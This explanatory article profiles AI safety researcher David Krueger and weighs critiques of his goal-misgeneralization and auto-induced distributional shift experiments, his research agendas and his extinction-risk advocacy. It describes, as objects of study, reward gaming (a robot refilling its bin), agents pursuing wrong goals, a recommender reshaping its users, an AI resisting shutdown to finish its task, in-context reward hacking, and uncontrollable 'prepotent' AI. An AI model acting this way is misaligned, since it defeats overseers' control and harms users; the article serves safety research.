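# David Krueger's influence on AI safety and the criticisms of his work

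## Who is David Krueger, and how did he come to influence AI safety?

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. He focuses on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and has argued about it with other AI researchers since he entered the field in 2013. He has tried to shape AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, by arguing inside deep learning laboratories, running experiments, writing long papers that list the problems the field should work on, and teaching younger researchers. Since 2025, he has also campaigned publicly. Critics say that his experiments are too simple to generalize, his research agendas are too broad to guide anyone, and his public warnings are alarmist.

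### Basic concepts

Most of the systems that worry Krueger come from deep learning. Engineers set up a neural network, made of many layers of simple numerical units, then feed it many examples and let an algorithm adjust the connections between the units until the errors shrink. They do not write rules for how the system should recognize a face or finish a sentence. In his memoir *Diary of a "Doomer"*, Krueger attributes the method's success to how a network represents data. It can use one unit for each attribute where a cruder scheme needs one for every combination of attributes, and its higher layers build objects out of the edges that lower layers detect. It learns these representations from examples because no one knows how to program them by hand. Engineers end up with a system that works, but they do not understand how it works, which is why Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's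 House of Commons that AI companies grow their systems rather than build them.

Reinforcement learning extends the approach to behaviour. A system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the results. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so an agent can earn a high reward without achieving their aim. Suppose a designer who wants a clean room rewards a robot for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin. The robot will earn more by repeatedly tipping out the bin and refilling it than by cleaning once and stopping.

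People usually finish training a system before they deploy it, or put it to use. Conditions in deployment rarely match those in training. If the data differ from the data the system learned from, researchers call the difference distributional shift. A system that did well in training may then perform badly or behave oddly.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In *AI Safety and AI Alignment*, Krueger (2023) introduced summer school students to the wider field of AI safety, which he divided into specification, robustness and assurance, as DeepMind researchers had proposed in 2018. Specification means defining what a system is for, and the robot with the bin is an example of a specification failure. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances, including distributional shift. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling the system once it is running.

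Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Krueger makes two basic arguments that AI poses such a risk. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) argued that human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources, and that AI could do the same to people. He also thinks many people would deploy a system that had a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. The second argument doesn't depend on malice or a robot uprising, only on someone being willing to risk other people's lives, and it explains why Krueger has never treated the problem as purely technical.

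### From Montreal to a campaign

Krueger studied mathematics at Reed College in Oregon and at the time expected human-level AI to be about a century away. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. Hinton was a professor in Toronto whose team had just won the leading image recognition contest with a deep network. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large technological risks, Krueger writes that worry about the effects of advanced AI, particularly existential risk, brought him into the field. He believes he was the second person ever to enter AI largely for that reason, though this would be hard to verify.

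Krueger started a master's degree at Montreal in 2013 and stayed for a doctorate. Mila lists Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as the professors he worked with. Bengio matters most here because he is one of the founders of deep learning and was at first an opponent. In 2018 Krueger interned with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-wrote a research agenda with Jan Leike, then a researcher there.

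As a graduate student, Krueger put many of his papers together late, according to his essay *Idea Economics*. He ran a first experiment to show that an idea worked, then found people who would run another of the necessary experiments in return for authorship. This is how he came to be on *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, which by his account had the longest author list at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. It is hard to judge how much credit he should get for papers produced this way, because he may have supplied the idea while others did most of the work.

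Krueger taught at the University of Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. He also joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, a UK government team set up in 2023 to study the most capable AI models, in its first year. The taskforce later became the UK AI Security Institute, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, lists Krueger as a former Research Director there. He returned to Montreal and Mila in 2024, and CIFAR appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2025.

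Krueger launched a blog, *The Real AI*, in September 2025, and in November he announced that Evitable, his new nonprofit for public campaigning, was hiring. He has since written in an online comment that he is working full-time on Evitable, which fits reports that he took leave from his faculty job for 2026.

The change was more gradual than those dates suggest. As a student, he had already told his laboratory in an email that "an even bigger priority is political change", because competing companies and nations would put the immediate payoff from powerful AI ahead of long-term risk. In the Future of Life Institute profile, from his Cambridge years, he called technical research unlikely to be decisive. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023), he said, "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved." He thought researchers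 could keep improving, but that the bar for existential safety was too high to reach, so at some point people would have to agree not to build or deploy certain systems. He said too few people were already convinced to make that happen, so academia and the wider world had to be persuaded too.

### Early advocacy and the "taboo"

Krueger arrived in Montreal expecting that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it. He remembers a labmate asking, over drinks, what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

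The argument became serious after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about how AI might surpass and then destroy humanity. Newspapers took it up, and AI researchers were annoyed. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the worry, then sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list with an article critical of the Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI. Krueger replied at once that he agreed more with "the alarmists" and thought the research priorities attached to the letter were not urgent enough. He also pointed his colleagues to a passage in them about an unsolved problem with shutdown. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task when it is off. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger's most vivid memory of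 the conversations around that time is of Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent.

All of this is Krueger's own account, given more than a decade later, after events had moved him closer to the mainstream. One part of it has outside support. When Mila won a grant for safety research in 2017, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, recalled meeting Bengio at a conference three years earlier and finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue". But the same commenter, writing in the thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, credited Bengio's change of mind to a Future of Life Institute conference held in 2017. Another commenter had heard a rumour that Krueger was one of the main people pushing safety at Mila and asked whether anyone could confirm it. The only reply didn't confirm it, but said that Krueger was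 working with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, to help people into AI safety, and had organized an online group for them.

Krueger states on his CV that he helped to source and write the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) confirms that the grant was worth $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million going to Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy wanted more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and it valued Bengio's laboratory because so many talented researchers passed through it. Some of its technical advisers had doubts about Bengio's research plan, and it left him and his students free to change direction. *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* does not mention Krueger's role. Open Philanthropy's staff spoke with Bengio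 and "several of his students" before recommending the grant, and Krueger could well have been among them, but the only evidence that he worked on the application is his own account.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in AI, extinction risk was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He wrote in *New Scientist* that, after several waves of hype had failed, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, he wrote, researchers thought they were ignorant and dismissed their fears as science fiction.

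The best support comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. He told O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press in 2023, that many researchers had been "silently speaking among each other" and that his organization had to coax them into speaking publicly. Hendrycks was promoting a statement on the subject at the time and had an interest in describing it as a breakthrough, but he was talking about people he had personally recruited. His remark is evidence that researchers were reticent, but not that anybody lost a job or a promotion. By his own account, Krueger talked about extinction at every chance he got and was mocked for it, but he still went on to DeepMind, Cambridge and a government research post. The word "taboo" is also hard to reconcile with his email to the laboratory, in which he wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI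 was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". The topic was probably embarrassing for most of the decade, especially when people spoke of extinction, but its standing seems to have begun to improve earlier than his testimony implies.

Bengio did change his mind, publicly and completely, but it is less clear that Krueger was the cause. Krueger pressed his case early and insistently in Bengio's own laboratory, and the 21 replies he wrote in that thread probably had some influence. However, the conference, the grant and a decade of rapid progress in AI all came between those emails and Bengio's signing of a warning about extinction.

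### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

That warning is the most visible thing Krueger has put his name to. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy. Hendrycks told O'Brien that the statement was deliberately short so that scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely, or what to do about them, could still sign. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

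*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was published. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and so did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. The list includes Krueger among the AI scientists and gives his Cambridge post.

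He has repeatedly said that he "initiated" the statement, and he explains what he means in *Idea Economics*. He wrote to a couple of dozen people he knew, saying that he would probably circulate a statement of this kind, that the details could matter a great deal, and that the strategy seemed to need experts in marketing or political campaigns, which he was not. At some point the Center for AI Safety decided on its own to go ahead. It kept Krueger informed, but he no longer had the final say, and he credits it with shaping the vision and doing the vast majority of the work. In his round-up *My last 7 blog posts*, he makes the weaker claim that "it was sorta my idea".

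The word "initiated" is accurate in the sense that Krueger proposed the project and got people talking about it, but it could mislead listeners into thinking he wrote or ran it. O'Brien's report, published the day the statement came out, describes him as an academic who "helped push for the letter" and Hendrycks's organization as the body that organized it. Krueger had wanted only independent academics to sign, so that no one could dismiss the statement as corporate publicity, but chief executives signed too. The press focused on them, and many readers did dismiss it as publicity, although by Krueger's count more than 100 AI professors had also signed. He now tends to think the executives' names were worth including, because they drew more attention and tied the companies to an admission.

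### Students, mentees and co-authors

Krueger also influences AI safety through teaching, though this influence is slower and harder to trace. By January 2023 he had seven PhD students at Cambridge. He told Trazzi that he had no grand agenda for them. He looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, put them together, and let them direct their own research.

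Krueger has repeatedly co-written papers with Lauro Langosco, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Usman Anwar. Langosco was first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Krasheninnikov worked with Joar Skalse, Niki Howe and Krueger on a formal definition of reward gaming, the problem in the example of the robot with the bin. He was also first author of a 2024 paper on whether language models learn during training to rely more on reliable sources. He has also studied activation steering, which controls a language model by altering its internal activity while it runs. Using a deliberately simple classification task, he found that the most common method, adding a fixed vector, did worse as the task grew more complex. He listed the lack of experiments on language models as one of the study's limitations.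 Anwar and Krasheninnikov contributed to a comparison of two steering methods on language models, which found that one was better at shifting a model's general behaviour and the other at tasks that require precision.

These papers show that the three worked with Krueger, but co-authorship doesn't establish that he supervised them. For example, a 2023 paper on the harms of increasingly agentic systems has twenty authors, including Krueger, Langosco and Krasheninnikov. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, lists Krueger as a mentor, but mentoring is a shorter and looser relationship than doctoral supervision.

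Krueger hired students who already cared about existential risk, so he can hardly take credit for persuading them. They also picked their own projects, so their results are weak evidence for the reach of his ideas. He did give them a place to work on extinction risk inside a mainstream machine learning department. Students who wanted to do this needed a professor there who would agree to supervise them, and in 2021 few departments had one.

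## What did the work on goal misgeneralization and self-caused data shifts show, and does it generalize?

The 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization and an earlier paper by Krueger on self-caused data shifts both describe AI systems that work well but do something their designers didn't want. A game-playing agent remains skilled in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A news recommender gets better at predicting clicks partly by changing its readers. All the experiments in the two papers use toy environments, simple simulated tasks designed to isolate one behaviour, so critics doubt they reveal much about more powerful AI.

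### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can fail under distributional shift. It may lose its competence, for instance when someone changes the contrast of the images it sees, an example from their conference slides. Or it may stay competent but misgeneralize its goal. They considered the second failure more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to make things arbitrarily bad, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Unlike the robot that keeps refilling its bin, an agent with the wrong goal earns a low score on a reward that may be correct.

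The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. In training, going right had earned as much as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The researchers then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and a larger share helped more.

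The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses its moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin.

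Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), so it followed colour rather than shape. They rewarded a last agent for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, though half were useless.

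The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), treats the agent as pursuing a goal and averages the probability of the path over all the goals it might have. The second, p_dev(τ), treats it as a device following a fixed rule and averages over the possible rules. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid where the researchers could do the whole calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that headed for the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and then got stuck.

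Krueger proposed this definition, which is his main contribution to the paper. The project started at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams of newcomers to do research. Jack Koch and Langosco each had the idea of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey conceived the CoinRun test. Krueger joined after the team had posted a first version. He also suggested an experiment that let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, and did a good deal of the writing. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" to replace the team's "objective robustness failure".

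Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described the problem in 2019, and people had discussed related worries online since at least 2016. The 2022 paper added the first experimental demonstrations. Krueger probably helped turn an idea from the AI safety forums into a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept, though he neither discovered the problem nor ran the experiments that made it known.

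### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger has a stronger claim to the concept of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) than to goal misgeneralization. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave this name to a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. ADS isn't always bad, since a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. But a recommender that makes its users easier to predict has changed the task instead of solving it.

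The paper is mainly about whether a system will learn to exploit such a shift. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden, and designers may unknowingly depend on it staying hidden. One way to hide it is to use a myopic learner, which improves only its immediate result and so gains nothing from changing its future data.

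To test whether this protection holds, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at that step but lowers the agent's reward by 1 at the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 a step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent that switches from constant cooperation to constant defection is ahead after one step, level after two and behind from then on. A myopic learner should defect. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to get better conditions later, and an agent that cooperates more than it defects fails the test.

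Plain myopic learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. The reward and the learners' own myopic training stayed the same, but the learners often failed. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The learners failed even when PBT ran after every move and judged them on that move alone, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation. A learner that tends to cooperate probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it gets 0 where a habitual defector gets −1/2, and PBT copies the cooperator.

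Something similar can happen without PBT. The researchers tested Q-learning, a common method that estimates what each action earns, and set it to ignore all future reward. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from cooperating twice in a row, which earns 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mainly from defecting twice in a row, which earns −1/2. The two estimates can end up about equal. In three of five runs, the agent failed the test and kept cooperating around 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

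The researchers also built a simulated news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how well the top article suited them. With population-based training (PBT), the recommender became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more overall. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. At low accuracy, PBT caused less shift than plain training.

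The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the simple tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement after every move. Context swapping didn't work in the news recommender.

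### Do the results generalize?

The most obvious objection to the CoinRun experiment is that the researchers made the goal ambiguous on purpose. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the agent had no way to learn whether its designers wanted it to get the coin or go right, so it is not surprising that it sometimes pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues accept this, writing that misgeneralization is unavoidable with such training data unless the learning algorithm happens to be biased towards the intended goal.

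In some experiments, however, the ambiguity was only partial. In Krueger's maze variation, the cheese could appear away from the exact corner, so the corner no longer predicted its position perfectly, but the agent kept using location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In the game with keys and chests, collecting keys was never the same as opening chests. These results are stronger evidence than CoinRun against the charge that the researchers gave the agent no way to tell which goal was intended.

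The colour result has held up less well. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that the original experiment had shrunk the images given to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, their first agent still chose the yellow gem over the red line, as did most of the next hundred. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

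The explanation is that computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that, given a green line and a yellow gem, agents that relied on green would go for the line and those that relied on red would go for the gem, and that chance decided which channel an agent relied on. Two agents could differ in this way even if only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, was different. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for a bit over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line, so other factors also mattered. Other people can reproduce the failure, but it does not show that agents in general prefer colour to shape.

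The CoinRun agent also may not ignore the coin completely. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels. It picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, mostly because the coin lay on its way. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead compared the ordinary agent with one that could not see the coin. The ordinary agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may still have been weakly drawn to it. That would fit the results of Dorn and colleagues (2023) in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, whose agents generally pursued a mixture of goals and often chose between them for no reason the researchers could find.

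The formal definition does little to settle such cases. It needs a list of the goals an agent might have and a judgement of how likely each one is. Langosco and colleagues admit that specifying these and doing the calculation both quickly become impractical in large environments. They could apply the definition in a grid where every possible goal was a square, but nobody can write down the equivalent list for a language model, so researchers still have to judge informally whether a system is pursuing a goal or just behaving oddly.

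Langosco and colleagues can reply that they were offering existence proofs. They wrote that showing that a plausible wrong goal existed was enough for their purposes. One clear case does refute the assumption that a correct reward guarantees a correct goal, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The further cases that Shah and colleagues published in 2022 are more useful for judging that, because some came from systems that nobody had built for the purpose. In the discussion thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, the researchers report that two of the cases, one of them from the language model InstructGPT, took no special effort to produce, though others did. In a reply preserved in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Shah recalls that a game about collecting apples and shields took quite a bit of adjustment before it gave clean results.

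It is unclear whether InstructGPT is an example of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would explain how best to rob a grocery store. This could be a competent system pursuing the wrong goal, but the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have rewarded the robbery advice, the problem was the reward. The model's developers guessed that some raters would have scored the advice highly and others poorly. Another attempt to find an example failed. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team suspected that a model used to summarizing news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no clear misgeneralized goal.

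One commenter in the thread thought the published examples were failures of capability and did not make rebellious AI more plausible. Another suggested that AI competently pursues a wrong goal only in unusual circumstances. One of the researchers agreed about the systems of the time but expected this to change as AI became more general and competent, a forecast that the experiments can't confirm. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also expected to see goal misgeneralization in larger models. They had firmer grounds, because retraining large language models with a new random seed already changes how they behave on unfamiliar data.

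The ADS paper has a similar weakness, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge: readers' interests in the news recommender shift because the researchers wrote a rule to make them shift. The simulation is therefore no evidence that real recommenders change people, or by how much, but it does show that a change in the training method can increase a shift that is already possible. Even this result depended on the kinds of user starting out in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changing faster than their interests. The prisoner's dilemma test is simpler but provides better evidence, because anyone can check the mechanism behind its result with the four numbers in the table.

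Reviewers also objected that the paper overlapped with work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they are about. Krueger agreed in an online comment that the two were very closely related. He answered that ADS also covers systems that don't make predictions, and that his subject was the incentive to cause the shift, which researchers on performative prediction were only slowly approaching. An early version of his paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, with Shane Legg of DeepMind as an additional author, was part of a 2019 workshop, before the paper that introduced performative prediction appeared in February 2020. The full ADS paper followed seven months later. His answer also fits the experiments, in which the environment and the reward stay the same and only the training method determines whether the agent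 exploits the shift. Researchers on performative prediction have since listed PBT, with credit to Krueger, among the ways a model could come to influence what it predicts.

### Where the two ideas stand now

Work on goal misgeneralization has moved from demonstrating the problem to trying to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI let an agent look at new CoinRun levels without reward, generate two guesses at what the reward might be, and ask a human to pick one. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary and the team tried it on only one game, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the team's hope that it could scale to a full solution.

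Krueger co-authored a more general attempt to address the problem, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the fact that ordinary training maximizes average reward, and never does so perfectly. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and an agent can earn at most 1 per maze, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may well produce such an agent. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of later mazes, and the agent loses more than half a point in each of those, its average loss will be above 0.45.

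Their alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a given maze and the reward the best possible agent would get there. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes where regret is greatest, and the agent is trained to reduce its regret in them. The adversary will soon find the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, because the corner-seeking agent does worst in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's largest regret within a small margin of the minimum possible, its reward will be within the same margin of the best possible under any later mix of the same mazes.

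The proof assumes that designers can generate the revealing situations during training and reward the agent correctly in them. In CoinRun that only requires moving a coin, but for a system deployed in the real world it may be the hardest part. The experiments again used simple grids, where ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better, and the more advanced ones did best, but none of them is the ideal method in the proof, and the agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

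For ADS, the closest later work concerns language models that act in the world and then read the results of their own actions. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues describe two ways this loop can lead a deployed model to pursue its objective harmfully: by refining its outputs and by refining its policy. Neither better prompts nor larger models removed the problem. They classify it as reward hacking, and the loop runs while the model is in use, whereas Krueger's experiments concern what training reveals. Still, a system's outputs change its own inputs in both cases, and the later work shows this in models that people deploy, without simulated readers whose tastes shift by rule.

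## Are Krueger's research agendas too broad to guide research?

Krueger's research agendas are much broader than the experiments on misplaced coins and shifting readers, which each isolate one behaviour. The first agenda, from 2020, has 29 directions for technical work, and the second, from 2024, has more than 200 questions. A researcher with a single three-year grant might reasonably ask where to start. Few people have published this criticism under their own names.

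### Twenty-nine directions

Krueger wrote the first agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), with Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They did not record who contributed what, but Critch is the first author, gave a podcast interview about the agenda, and wrote a follow-up. They wanted to discuss extinction without assuming that AI would first outdo people at everything. Their central term is prepotent AI. A system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A system can still be prepotent if people could redirect the change.

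A prepotent system need not be generally intelligent. A virus can kill a more complex animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think AI that replicated quickly enough could overwhelm civilization in a similar way. AI that could do science and engineering without human help, or manipulate whole nations, might also be prepotent. They expect most prepotent systems to be deadly unless people work hard to make them safe. Humans need oxygen, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars, so an unstoppable change to the planet would probably remove something people need. Critch and Krueger do not estimate how much safety work would be enough.

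"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES), Krueger's 2020 paper with Andrew Critch, sorts its research directions by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it. An institution counts as one person if it acts like a single person.

| People | AI systems | Directions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 12 | Transparency and explainability |
| One | Several | 8 | Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning |
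| Several | One | 5 | Shareable execution control |
| Several | Several | 4 | Human-compatible equilibria |

Within each group, Critch and Krueger ask whether people can understand the AI, instruct it, and regain control if understanding and instruction fail. For each direction, they give a motivating scenario, existing work to build on and possible harmful side effects. The ninth direction, on shutdown and handoff, concerns one person's control of one system and takes up the problem Krueger had raised with his Montreal colleagues. Turning off a faulty program is easy if nothing depends on it, but if it is flying a plane, someone has to be ready to take over. They point out that the internet has no owner and is already hard to shut down. A method for shutdown and handoff must also generalize to more capable systems, because they worry that techniques that only work on present-day AI will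 give people a false sense of security.

Most earlier safety research dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argue that solving that case would soon create a more complicated one, because owners would want to sell copies, rivals would imitate the system, and outsiders would demand a share of control. They compare this to the flash crash of 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted and stock prices suddenly collapsed. They expect the world to end up with several people and several systems, yet only four of their 29 research directions deal with that situation.

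### Eighteen challenges

Usman Anwar led the 2024 agenda, according to *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, BuzzRobot's announcement of a talk he gave. The agenda has 42 authors. Krueger is listed as an adviser and appears last, where machine learning papers usually put the senior researcher. Fourteen others are credited with major contributions, so it would be wrong to treat the choice of questions as mainly Krueger's.

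*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) identifies 18 challenges. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six the methods for developing and deploying them, and five their place in society, including misuse, jobs and governance. The paper lists 200 or more questions, each meant to be about the right size for a dissertation.

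One challenge is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. The project page for *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes this ability as central to the models' success, but researchers do not fully understand how it works. The model may be matching patterns from its training data in a sophisticated way, or it may have learned to run its own learning process, known as mesa-optimization. This matters for safety because users can teach a model things in a prompt that its developers never tested. Anwar and colleagues therefore ask which behaviours a prompt can specify, and how the training data and the model's design affect in-context learning. A doctoral student could start on the data question by comparing small models trained on different datasets.

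### Accidents, misuse and gradual disempowerment

Krueger has also argued for a broader classification of existential risks from AI, which people often divide into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he called this distinction "a harmful meme" and asked others to stop making it without caveats. He objects to the idea that the two categories cover everything, not to the words themselves.

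Engineers might disable a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worry that it will make the car look overcautious beside competitors' cars. They don't want a crash, but they can see that one has become more likely. Krueger thinks that calling such a crash an accident suggests nobody foresaw it or was negligent. The subtitle of his post mentions "structural risk", which is harm that arises more from people's situation, such as commercial competition, than from one person's mistake or malice. Some commenters found the original distinction perfectly natural, since developers either intend a disaster or they don't. That distinction covers every case, but it doesn't help much with the car, where the remedy may be a rule that binds all the competitors.

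*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this way of thinking much further, arguing that humanity could lose control without any AI rebelling. Krueger is the fifth of its six authors. Jan Kulveit, the first author, summarizes the argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*: economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them, so they will probably serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful.

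In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour have less reason to represent them. AI also produces more and more of the culture, which no longer has to keep people productive or even alive. These changes reinforce each other. For example, people who live on investments instead of wages need the state to protect their property, just as the state has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions won't be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

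In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment come down to misaligned AI or to a few people gaining too much power. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital, which AI can invest for them, and that as long as they have the money, they will also decide which culture sells. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could all lose power if their AI advisers told them the truth. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He would also leave much of the work until later, when the problems are easier to see and AI can help solve them.

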